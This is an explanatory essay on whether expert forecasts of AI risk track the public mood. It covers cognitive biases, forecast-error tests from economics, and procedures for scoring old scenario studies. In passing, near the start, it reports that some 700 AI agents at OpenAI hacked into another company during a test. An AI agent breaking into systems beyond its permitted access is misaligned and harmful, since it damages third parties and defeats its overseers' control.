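# Do expert forecasts of AI risk reflect the mood of the moment, and can scoring old forecasts tell us?

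## What does it mean to say that a forecast reflects current sentiment?

A forecast shows sentiment projection when it leans toward the optimism or pessimism of its day more than the evidence then available justified. People who reread old forecasts often think they see this. In *The future revisited* (2006), van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues re-examined a Dutch government advisory council's 1977 survey of the Netherlands in the year 2000. They concluded that such surveys are often "products of the time in which they came about", in both choice of topics and content. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) reached a similar view in *What we got wrong*, its review of failed predictions. It found that authors who are too close to the present overrate its concerns and project them into the future. Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to humanity are open to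 the same suspicion, because experts make them during a loud public argument and nobody can yet check the gravest ones.

For example, anxiety about AI had reached "new highs" by the second week of September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Over the summer, some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at the developer OpenAI had hacked into another company during a test. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, a rival developer, warning that the leading firms were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI in line with human values, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

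Suppose a machine-learning researcher was asked that week how probable it is that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a question from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5%. The researcher would have answered 5% in the spring but now answers 15%. What would show that the extra ten points came from the mood that month and not from the evidence?

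A forecast alone can't show whether it reflects current sentiment, and the researcher who gave it may not know either. One has to compare it with the same person's forecasts in calmer months, with forecasts from people who had the same information in a different climate, and eventually with what happened. One also needs a measure of the mood that doesn't come from the forecasts themselves. Otherwise, gloomy forecasts become the evidence for the gloom that is supposed to explain them. Economists have ways to get such a measure. *Measuring Financial Sentiment to Predict Financial Instability* (2015), for instance, counted the excitement words in a Reuters news feed, subtracted the anxiety words and divided by the number of articles.

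### Four things that look like sentiment projection

Bad news about AI safety should raise estimates of AI risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the increase. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If events like those of the summer are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds double to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. To reach 15%, the researcher would have to think such events about 3.4 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. So if two is the right ratio, the evidence justified 4.5 of the extra ten points, and the other 5.5 may be sentiment projection.

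Nobody knows the right ratio. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that same week that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Revising a forecast is not in itself a fault. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, moved his expected date for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, calls that change healthy.

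Some people stay hopeful or fearful about AI regardless of the current mood. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. When asked on a five-point scale whether the catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety group had only about ten people, and a single survey cannot prove that an outlook lasts. Still, views so closely tied to a person's job and picture of the technology are unlikely to come from the mood of a single month.

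Lasting differences of this kind can look like a change of mood when the respondents change between surveys. At a public event at Harvard more than two years after the 2023 survey, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question, and its median fell in the 40–60% band. Plotted on one line, the two medians would look like a tenfold rise in fear. *Views on AI Existential Risk* gives other reasons for much of the gap, including an audience that had chosen to attend and a slightly different question.

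Wishful thinking reflects what the forecaster wants, whatever the current mood. A 2012 report for the European Union, *Global Trends to 2030*, said that the spread of human rights ideals was "gradually delegitimising the use of force". EUISS describes this as a future its authors wanted to see. Some forecasts reflect both mood and wishful thinking. EUISS traces the expectation that China would become a democracy, which was popular around the time of the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, to the spirit of that year and to hope.

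A forecast can go wrong simply by extending a past trend, without any influence from sentiment. A 1983 American article noted that if married women kept entering paid work at the pace they had between 1960 and 1980, their participation rate would match that of married men, 97.1%, within fifteen years. EUISS reports that the rate levelled off near 60% in the early 1990s.

Extrapolation and mood affect forecasts somewhat differently. Someone who extrapolates bases each forecast on that quantity's own past, so a fast-growing firm gets an optimistic forecast and a struggling firm a pessimistic one. A shared mood should push the forecasts for both firms in the same direction. Barmpoutis (2014), in *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts*, found signs of both in financial analysts' long-term forecasts. Their errors were larger for growth firms and large firms, as one would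 expect from extrapolation, but their expectations also rose and fell together across firms of every size. That common movement may reflect a shared mood, though a real change in the economic outlook would also produce it.

### The two-part test

These distinctions lead to a test with two parts. The first is whether forecasts move with the mood after accounting for the evidence that arrived in the same period. The second is whether forecasts turn out too optimistic after cheerful periods and too pessimistic after gloomy ones.

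If forecasts move with the mood but their errors don't lean the same way, the movement is what justified updating would produce, since events can change both the mood and the sensible forecast. Errors that lean the same way in good times and bad suggest temperament or wishful thinking. Extrapolation is harder to rule out, because a rising trend both improves people's mood and leads them to expect it to continue. To check for it, we can compare the experts with a simple baseline forecast, such as "the trend continues". If the experts make the same errors as the baseline, there is little error left for mood to explain.

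The size and direction of an error need separate measures. The usual measure of size for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who makes ten 70% forecasts and is right about seven of the events happening averages 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

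Signed error can distinguish an optimist from a pessimist, which the Brier score cannot do because squaring removes the direction of the error. Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, on a scale where higher means a better future. If an economist forecasts growth of 3% and growth is 1%, the signed error is +2 percentage points, which is excess optimism. For a bad event, we first reverse the scale by using the probability that the event won't happen. A 10% chance of catastrophe becomes a 90% chance of no catastrophe, and if none comes, the signed error is 90 − 100 = −10 points.

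A forecaster can get that −10 without having been too pessimistic. If someone made ten well-judged forecasts of this kind and one of the disasters happened, they would score −10 nine times and +90 once, which averages to zero. We can only detect bias from a pattern across many forecasts, and we will never have such a pattern for estimates of human extinction.

Scorers also need to decide which outcomes count as better before they start. Van der Duin and colleagues found that the Dutch survey of 1977 forecast far too high an oil price. If cheap oil counts as the better future, that forecast was too pessimistic. They suggest that the power of the OPEC oil cartel had overwhelmed people during the oil crisis. That would fit sentiment projection, but it is their conjecture. They had no separate measure of the mood, and extrapolating from the prices of the early 1970s would also have produced too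 high a forecast.

Economics has a more exact version of the second part of the test. *The Excess Returns of "Quality" Stocks* (2016) states that if company analysts were rational, nobody could predict their errors from information available when they made their forecasts. That information includes the mood of the day. *Measuring Financial Sentiment* uses an equation to predict US growth in each quarter from the consensus forecast that professional economists made a quarter earlier, then adds its news-sentiment series. If sentiment improves the prediction, the forecasters did not use it correctly.

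Forecasters gave the mood too much weight if growth falls short of the forecast when the mood is high, and too little if growth beats the forecast at such times. The same researchers confirmed that the consensus forecast was unbiased from 1996 to 2014, but this alone doesn't show that forecasters weighed the mood correctly, because errors of +1 in cheerful years and −1 in gloomy ones also average to zero.

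### What each kind of document lets one check

A scenario study describes one or more possible futures, often without probabilities. The Dutch survey had two variants, one in which economic growth continued and another in which it slowly stopped. Readers can ask which futures the authors thought worth describing, which they left out, and whether events fell within their range. (Total mobility in 2000 was roughly midway between the two variants.) The survey can't be given a Brier score because neither variant had a probability. Some claims can't be checked at all. EUISS gives the example of a prediction that people would feel empowered as part of a global human community.

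A probability forecast attaches a number to a defined event, usually with a deadline. It can be scored later if the definition is precise enough for someone to establish whether the event happened. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the extinction estimates of September 2026, arguing that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is strong against a lone figure of "more than 10%", which ten uneventful years would not refute, but much weaker against a forecaster who also answers fifty nearer-term questions about AI accidents, laws and capabilities.

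An expert survey collects many people's answers at one date, often as probability forecasts. It allows comparison between groups and, where the organisers repeat the same questions, between years, which the first part of the test requires. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked how likely it was that machines would far surpass human performance within 30 years of matching people in most professions. They reported the groups separately, and the median was 90% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. A pooled figure would depend heavily on how many people from each group had replied.

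### Who answers, and why governments care

Surveys of AI risk mainly question machine-learning researchers, AI-risk specialists, superforecasters and the public. The researchers build the systems, but most do not study catastrophe. The specialists do study it, and many chose the work because they were already worried about the danger. Organisers choose superforecasters, who are generalists, for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions, though *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary between studies. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In its late spring 2026 survey, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe that kills at least a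 tenth of humanity by 2100 was about twice as likely as the median superforecaster did. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whose answer should count for more, since AI researchers lack forecasting expertise and superforecasters lack knowledge of the field.

Such numbers have entered political argument all the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, cites a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, should AI come to outperform people at every task. In November 2026 Sandle, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. (That is a preference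 about policy. No outcome could show it to be correct or mistaken in the way that an outcome can for a forecast.)

A legislator who consults experts wants more than the newspapers already supply. Experts can add to the news by using their knowledge of the technology to interpret the week's events. If their forecasts only reflect current sentiment, the legislator counts the same headlines twice, once directly and once through the survey, and in a quiet year this gives false comfort. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible and consequential rather than debate precise probabilities. With that approach, an error of a few percentage points matters less, but current sentiment can still influence which scenarios seem plausible.

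## Why might experts carry the present mood into the future?

Experts who know far more about AI than journalists do could still share the mood of the news coverage. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this and tested them mostly on students and other members of the public. Economists have better evidence on professionals, because they have decades of dated forecasts and know the outcomes.

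### Projection bias

Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) collects the evidence for it and models it formally. Its clearest example is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack that would arrive a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and all of them knew at which of those two times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

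| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers correctly expected to want unhealthy food more when hungry. But their choices also depended on how hungry they were when choosing, which should not have mattered. Among those whose snack would arrive after lunch, 42% of workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten.

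Loewenstein and colleagues express this as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility given one's present state

Utility means how much a person enjoys something. An α of 0 means the person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and an α of 1 means she assumes they will never change. If we use the snack shares as a rough measure of utility, the hungry workers who expected to be full were off by 16 percentage points out of a range of 52, which gives an α of about 0.3. The full workers who expected to be hungry were off by 22 points, which gives an α of about 0.4.

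People make the same mistake about others. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups knew which way the other's valuation would differ, but they adjusted too little from their own, even though the experimenters paid for accurate guesses.

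Projection bias is an error in predicting how people will feel. Most forecasts are about what will happen, and for the probability of a defined event the bias is only an analogy. It matters more directly when a survey asks how good or bad some future would be, since the answer depends partly on how people living in that future would experience it. For example, healthy people rate the quality of life on long-term kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rate it at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to a failure to foresee how well people adapt, and forecasters imagining a very different society could make the same mistake.

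### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic, a shortcut by which people judge a technology's risks and benefits from how they feel about it, applies to forecasts of risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested it on more than 200 University of Oregon students in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Each student rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again.

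Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Finucane and colleagues infer that the text made students like nuclear power more, and that this liking affected both ratings.

The effect often failed to appear. Each text was meant to move the rating it was about in a particular direction, and did so in only half of 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

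In another experiment, the same researchers had 54 Australian students rate 23 hazards, and gave about half of them only around five seconds per rating. Hurried people have less time to analyse, so they should rely more on feeling. Students who rated a given hazard as riskier also tended to rate it as less beneficial, with an average correlation of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Within each student's own ratings across hazards, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without) and only approached statistical significance.

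*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) reports two well-powered studies that replicated the basic result. They also found some evidence that the link between judged risk and judged benefit can depend on incidental mood, meaning a mood unrelated to the technology. Of all the experiments here, these two come closest to showing that sentiment affects judgements of risk.

If the affect heuristic operates among AI experts, a wave of enthusiasm should lower their estimates of risk and raise their estimates of benefit, even when the news concerned only one of the two. But it may not operate among experts. The participants in Finucane's study were undergraduates with no special knowledge, who gave ratings on a scale and had no probabilities to defend. Paul Slovic, one of Finucane's co-authors, has reported that experts' judgements of risk correlate highly with technical estimates of yearly deaths.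 No such statistics exist for AI catastrophe, so experts have less evidence to check their feelings against.

### Vivid events

People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in the 1970s. A forecaster who uses it will raise an estimate after a dramatic accident, and may raise it too far because the accident is easy to recall.

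The availability heuristic is hard to separate from the affect heuristic. Finucane and colleagues wrote a text to make nuclear power seem risky, and it named the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A student who then rated nuclear power as riskier might have been influenced by how easily the accidents came to mind, by how frightening they were, or by the evidence they provide about reactors. The researchers acknowledge that availability may work partly through feelings, since the examples people recall often have feelings attached.

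An experiment in France comes closer to forecasting the future of a whole society. Neuroscientist Ewa Lombard describes it in *Why We Feel the Future Differently*, an interview in the magazine FARSIGHT. When the experimenters drew attention to bad episodes in French history, participants became more pessimistic about the country's future, especially those who already saw French society as falling apart. The participants presumably knew the outline of that history beforehand, so a change in what was on their minds explains the result better than new evidence does.

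An AI incident in the news, such as the hack by OpenAI's agents, is usually both vivid and informative, but time may help to separate the two effects. The memory fades within months, while the evidence keeps most of its value. If a risk estimate jumps after an incident and then drifts back without any reassuring news, that would suggest that availability contributed to the jump.

### Optimism about one's own field

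Experts may also be too hopeful about the technology they work on. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examines two large Delphi surveys of technology, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Austrian survey ran from 1996 to 1998, with a standard horizon of 15 years and about 250 experts on its panels, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

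Tichy found that the experts were more optimistic about topics they rated themselves as knowing more about. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, above all about whether an innovation would come about, how new it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially. He attributes this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to adopt it.

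Tichy compared groups of experts with one another. He could hardly have compared their forecasts with outcomes, because most of the Austrian forecasts still had more than a decade to run when he wrote. The specialists might have been more hopeful because they knew more. But experts in business and at universities differed even though both groups had given their own knowledge the top rating, which makes self-interest or involvement a more likely explanation. Tichy recommends that organisers mix specialists with less specialised experts from different kinds of employer.

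Optimism of this sort would persist in gloomy years too, so it is not sentiment projection. Some of financial professionals' overconfidence may be less permanent. Menkhoff's *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* compared forecasters' ratings of their own performance with their actual performance. It found that experienced forecasters were less overconfident and those with recent successes were more overconfident. Many forecasters have recent successes during a boom, so overconfidence may rise then.

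### Investors after good and bad years

None of these experiments follows experts' forecasts through several changes of mood, but economists can do this with investors' forecasts. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) combined six surveys that together cover 1963 to 2011. Their main source was a Gallup poll that asked investors how optimistic or pessimistic they were about the stock market over the next year. For part of the period, Gallup also asked what percentage return investors expected, which let the researchers convert the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists into an expected return.

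The return investors expected peaked at 14.27% in January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom and just before the crash. It was lowest, at 3.9%, in February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis and just before a long recovery. The average yearly return between 1997 and 2011 was 8.1%.

The respondents understood the question and answered it with care. The Gallup series had a correlation of 0.77 with a separate survey of chief financial officers at large American companies, and 0.60 with a series based on the outlook of more than 120 investment newsletters. Investors also put more money into mutual funds when they said they expected higher returns. In all six surveys, expectations tended to be high when the market had recently done well.

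After high past returns, investors expected more than they got, according to Shleifer's *The Return of Survey Expectations*, a summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The correlation between expectations in the Gallup survey and the following year's return was slightly negative but not statistically significant. Bad years did not reliably follow high expectations, but neither did the good years investors expected.

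In surveys, investors expect higher returns in good times, which standard theory has trouble explaining. In several influential models, rational investors expect lower returns in good times, because they then need less reward for bearing risk and so pay higher prices. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) also point to this conflict.

Forecasts were too high after cheerful periods, which meets the second part of the test in the previous section. This pattern doesn't show whether mood or extrapolation was responsible, because gloom and falling prices tend to occur together. FARSIGHT quotes Lombard as saying that collective pessimism grows during downturns.

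Stock returns are also peculiar to forecast because optimistic investors push up the price when they buy, which leaves less room for later gains. Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys are much more accurate on inflation and employment, where market participants sometimes forecast better than sophisticated statistical models. The stock market alone therefore doesn't show that recent events mislead experts in other fields as much.

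### Comparing errors with revisions

A test that Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015 works for many kinds of forecast and needs no measure of mood. It compares the size of a forecaster's change of mind with the error that remains afterwards. The equation is

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

Both forecasts are for the same date. The left side is the forecast error. Its sign is the opposite of the one used earlier, so a positive error here means the forecast was too low. The bracket on the right is the revision. The researcher collects many pairs of errors and revisions and estimates the slope b.

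If forecasters have all the available information and use it rationally, the slope b is zero, because nobody can predict the error from the revision. A positive slope means outcomes tend to go further in the direction of the revision than forecasters expected, so they underreacted to the news. A negative slope means outcomes tend not to go as far as they expected, so they overreacted.

For example, suppose an economist expects growth of 2% next year, then hears good news and raises her forecast to 3%, a revision of +1 point. If her past record gives a slope of −0.5 and a is zero, we should expect an error of −0.5 points, which means growth of about 2.5%. The news justified half of her revision. If her slope is +0.5, we should expect growth of 3.5%, and she should have raised her forecast by 1.5 points. If bad news leads her to cut her forecast from 2% to 1% and her slope is −0.5, growth will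 probably be about 1.5%.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran this regression in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), using two long-running American surveys of professional forecasters, each with about 40 participants at a time. They had 22 series of forecasts, which looked about a year ahead and covered growth, inflation, unemployment, housing starts, interest rates and other quantities. The longest series ran from 1968 to 2016. To be fair to the forecasters, the researchers compared most of the forecasts with the first official figures rather than later revisions.

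Individual forecasters typically overreacted to news. When one of them raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it, and only a few series, such as short-term interest rates, showed the opposite. But when the researchers averaged the forecasts into a consensus, it generally underreacted to the same news, so when the consensus rose, the outcome tended to exceed it.

### How a panel can underreact when its members overreact

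Both results can hold because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Imagine a large panel whose members all expect growth of 2%. Each then reads a different report on the economy. The reports are right on average, but each is so unreliable that a rational reader should move only a fifth of the way toward it. A forecaster whose report indicates 4% should therefore raise her forecast to 2.4%. If she raises it to 2.6% instead, she has overreacted. Over many such occasions, growth will average 2.4% and her forecasts will be too high.

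In a year when the reports average 4% across the whole panel, growth will be close to 4%, because the individual errors in so many reports cancel out. But the average forecast is only 2.6%, about 1.4 points too low, because each member saw only one unreliable report and adjusted cautiously. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the forecasters were too slow to change their minds.

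The result changes if everyone reads the same report. The other members then know nothing that she doesn't, so the justified forecast is 2.4% for all of them, and the consensus of 2.6% is an overreaction too. A shared mood would usually come from news that everybody has seen, so it falls under this second case. Bordalo and colleagues cite an example from company analysis, where a firm tends to disappoint after the consensus forecast of its long-term earnings growth goes up.

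Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with a model they call diagnostic expectations. In this model, a forecaster who gets good news gives too much weight to the outcomes it has made more likely, and so revises the forecast in the right direction but too far. They estimate that forecasters react to news, on average, about 50% more strongly than rational forecasters would, changing a forecast by one and a half points when the evidence justifies a change of one.

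That resembles sentiment projection but is not the same thing. The researchers measured reactions to news and did not measure mood separately. They also found that forecasters often revised in different directions in the same quarter, which would be unlikely if a common mood drove most revisions. Other economists blame overconfidence in one's own information, or incentives. A forecaster who gains only from being the most accurate may stress private information to stand out from the crowd.

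### Learning, horizons and feedback

Some apparent overreaction may be sensible learning about an unstable world. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the economy's long-run growth rate has changed. After two weak quarters she cuts her forecast sharply, in case the rate has changed. If no change comes for thirty years, a researcher who runs the regression on the whole record will find a negative slope for her, even though her caution was reasonable given what she knew at the time.

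Errors in interest rate forecasts are easier to see afterwards. Bordalo and colleagues found that consensus forecasts of interest rates were systematically too high, probably because rates fell over the whole period and forecasters adjusted only partly. By 2016 it was clear that the decline had lasted for decades, but a forecaster in 1990 could not have known that it would.

Learning explains individual series better than it explains the general pattern. Rational learners would overreact in some series and underreact in others, but individual forecasters mostly overreacted. Still, the 22 series are not 22 independent tests, because they all concern the American economy over overlapping decades and several are closely related interest rates. The learning argument is stronger for AI, because nobody has a long record from which to tell a lasting change from a passing one.

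One can also object that these are short-range forecasts with fast feedback, unlike forecasts of AI risk. A professional who forecasts unemployment makes a new forecast every quarter and learns within about a year how far off each one was. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that how well experts judge uncertainty depends largely on whether the task lets them learn to do it well. They add that we usually have little or no objective record of how well experts perform, except in short-term tasks such as forecasting the weather or weekly demand for a product.

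The objection can work in either direction. People who overreact even when feedback regularly corrects them may overreact more without it. Research on company earnings, which Bordalo and colleagues review, fits that view: individual analysts overreact when forecasting long-term growth but underreact when forecasting the coming year. But "long-term" for an analyst means several years, and most of one quarter's news has no bearing on the state of the world in 2100. A careful forecaster may have little reason to revise a forecast for 2100, and a regression on revisions can't detect a mood that was present in the first forecast and never changed.

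## How can an old scenario study be scored against what happened?

The economists' tests rely on dated numerical forecasts, but an old scenario study is usually a few hundred pages of prose, much of it hedged. Scorers have to turn that prose into claims that others can check before they can test whether the mood of the time biased the study.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tried to score 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 that made forecasts at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned the work to find out how far it could trust such documents. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts, because so many are vague, lack probabilities or have no rival method to compare them with. A sound scoring procedure has to deal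 with each of these problems.

### Choosing studies and extracting claims

The scorer should first choose studies by a rule that ignores how famous they are and how badly they failed. Muehlhauser observes that believers in long-range forecasting tend to list a few prescient forecasts, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. A collection of failures, such as the one EUISS reviewed, can show what went wrong in those cases but not how often forecasts fail.

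A scorer who samples only famous studies may find a link between mood and content that doesn't exist among all the studies written. A gloomy book probably sells best in a gloomy year, so studies become famous partly because their tone suits the time. Open Philanthropy chose its documents for analytical rigour and relevance to its own mission, and the list includes well-known titles such as *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and *The Year 2000* (1967). A better sample for testing the effect of mood would be every long-range study that a given set of planning bodies published between two dates, or a random draw from a library catalogue.

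The next step is to extract every checkable claim, including the dull ones. Mullins required each forecast to have a clear time frame, a due date that had passed, an identifiable forecasting method and reasonably specific wording. Her team split compound claims into separate ones. They extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 assessable and verified 435. They left most of the others unverified because they ran out of time or could not find good enough data.

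Losses on this scale matter if hopeful and gloomy claims are discarded at different rates. "Relations between nations will improve" is harder to check than "oil will cost twice as much". Before discarding anything, the scorer should mark each claim as positive, negative or neutral, and report how many of each kind were lost. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues coded claims this way in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*. In scenarios that Turkish students wrote about a ban on Syrian refugees, 48% of the forecasts were negative, 28% positive and 24% neutral.

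Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) suggests that the easiest part of *The Year 2000* to evaluate may be a list of 100 items about technology. But authors' hopes and fears for society may show more clearly in the chapters that are harder to score, so scoring only the easy parts of a study could miss them.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Each claim then needs resolution criteria and a named source of data. Some claims are nearly specific enough to score as written, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000 is ambiguous, since it could mean one universal vaccine or the wide delivery of several ordinary ones. Muehlhauser also cites a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different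 decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A scorer can keep an ambiguous claim only if the verdict is the same under every reasonable reading.

Mullins's team even found forecasts that seemed to have already come true when they were made. The same 1964 study forecast that soldiers would be using a light rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The team assumed that they were misreading the forecast.

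Precise claims can be hard to check too. One 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The team found two sources, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which have since broken up. Mullins normally wanted two independent sources, but accepted one for the 15% of verified forecasts on which a single body, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, was the recognised authority.

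The scorer also has to decide how early or late an event may come and still count as correct. Mullins allowed 30% of the forecast's length on either side, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. For a test of mood, recording the size and direction of the miss is better than recording only success or failure. If a study forecast solar cells with 40% efficiency and they reached 36%, the signed error (forecast minus outcome) is +4 percentage points.

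Mullins recorded a signed error in years, and describes a method as optimistic if it tends to expect events too soon. That description suits a new vaccine, but expecting a famine or a war too soon is pessimistic, so anyone scoring forecasts for mood has to reverse the sign for bad events. An error in years also exists only for events that happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. If hopeful authors forecast many inventions that never came, their worst errors are missing from the average.

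Scorers should make all these decisions before anyone looks up the outcomes, to guard against hindsight bias. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, describe this as the common tendency to believe wrongly, after an event, that one had guessed the outcome. A scorer with this bias would read vague sentences generously if they now look prescient. Gill and colleagues warn that poorly specified claims are easy to defend after the fact, and they recommend publishing a plan before the research begins.

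Mullins's study had such a plan, according to Muehlhauser. But her team also refined their rules as they went, for instance by deciding to judge forecasts of yearly growth in the last year of the period. Some refinement is unavoidable with such varied material. A scorer can reduce the problem by working out the rules on a trial batch of claims and leaving that batch out of the results.

### Who judges the outcomes

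The people who judge outcomes should not know when a study appeared or how optimistic it was. A judge who knows that a claim comes from a notorious 1970s book about collapse may look harder for evidence against it. For numerical claims, the judge doesn't need to see the forecast. One person writes the question "What was the world's population in 2000?", the judge answers it, and a third person compares the answer with the forecast. Claims about events are harder to disguise, since a reference to the Soviet Union, for example, reveals the era. Pairing each claim with its opposite ("crime rose", "crime fell") at least keeps the judge from knowing which one the study made.

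At least two people should judge each claim independently, and the scorer should report how often they agreed. Some of that agreement will be due to chance. Suppose two people each decide that 60 of 100 claims came true, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 52% of claims (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides their agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved, which here gives (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. That is uncomfortably low if the result depends on a few dozen claims.

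In Mullins's study, a senior analyst checked each verification. This is weaker than a second independent judgement because the checker has seen the first answer. Her researchers also rated how much interpretation each forecast had needed, on a scale from 1 (all interpretation) to 5 (none). About 41% needed moderate interpretation or more. With ratings like these, a scorer can repeat the analysis on only the clearest claims and see whether the result holds.

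Coders also need a rule for forecasts on which they find no evidence. Wicke and colleagues listed reliable news and data sources beforehand and counted a forecast as wrong if they found no evidence that it had come true within six months. They acknowledge that this may understate accuracy. It could also distort a test for optimism, because if newspapers cover disasters more readily than slow improvements, some good outcomes will go unrecorded and hopeful forecasts will look less accurate than they were. Coders can avoid this by putting unresolved claims in a separate category.

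A scorer who is depressed about the present will more easily see gloomy forecasts as fulfilled. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), reviewed a forecast he had written in 2010 about how international power might work in an unstable world. He found that the pessimistic parts had held up best, and concluded that he was "a hopeless optimist". He may be right, but he knew the outcomes, picked the passages himself and seems to have judged partly by feel (he wrote that one forecast "feels like a good call, unfortunately").

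In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) say that American intelligence analysts also prefer critical review to measurement. They argue that experts who assess themselves by critical review often draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

To check whether scorers' moods affect their scores, the organisers can ask each scorer how well the world is going, assign the claims at random, and see whether the more pessimistic scorers find more bad outcomes. They can also recruit scorers who disagree with each other. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on divisive issues and use agreed scorecards to hold each other to them. For an old scenario study, an optimist and a pessimist would agree on the scoring criteria before either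 looked at the results.

Language models could make it easy to extract claims from thousands of old texts. They are less suited to judging how reasonable a forecast was, because their training text usually includes the outcome, and deleting the date from the forecast does not remove that information from the model.

### Turning words into numbers

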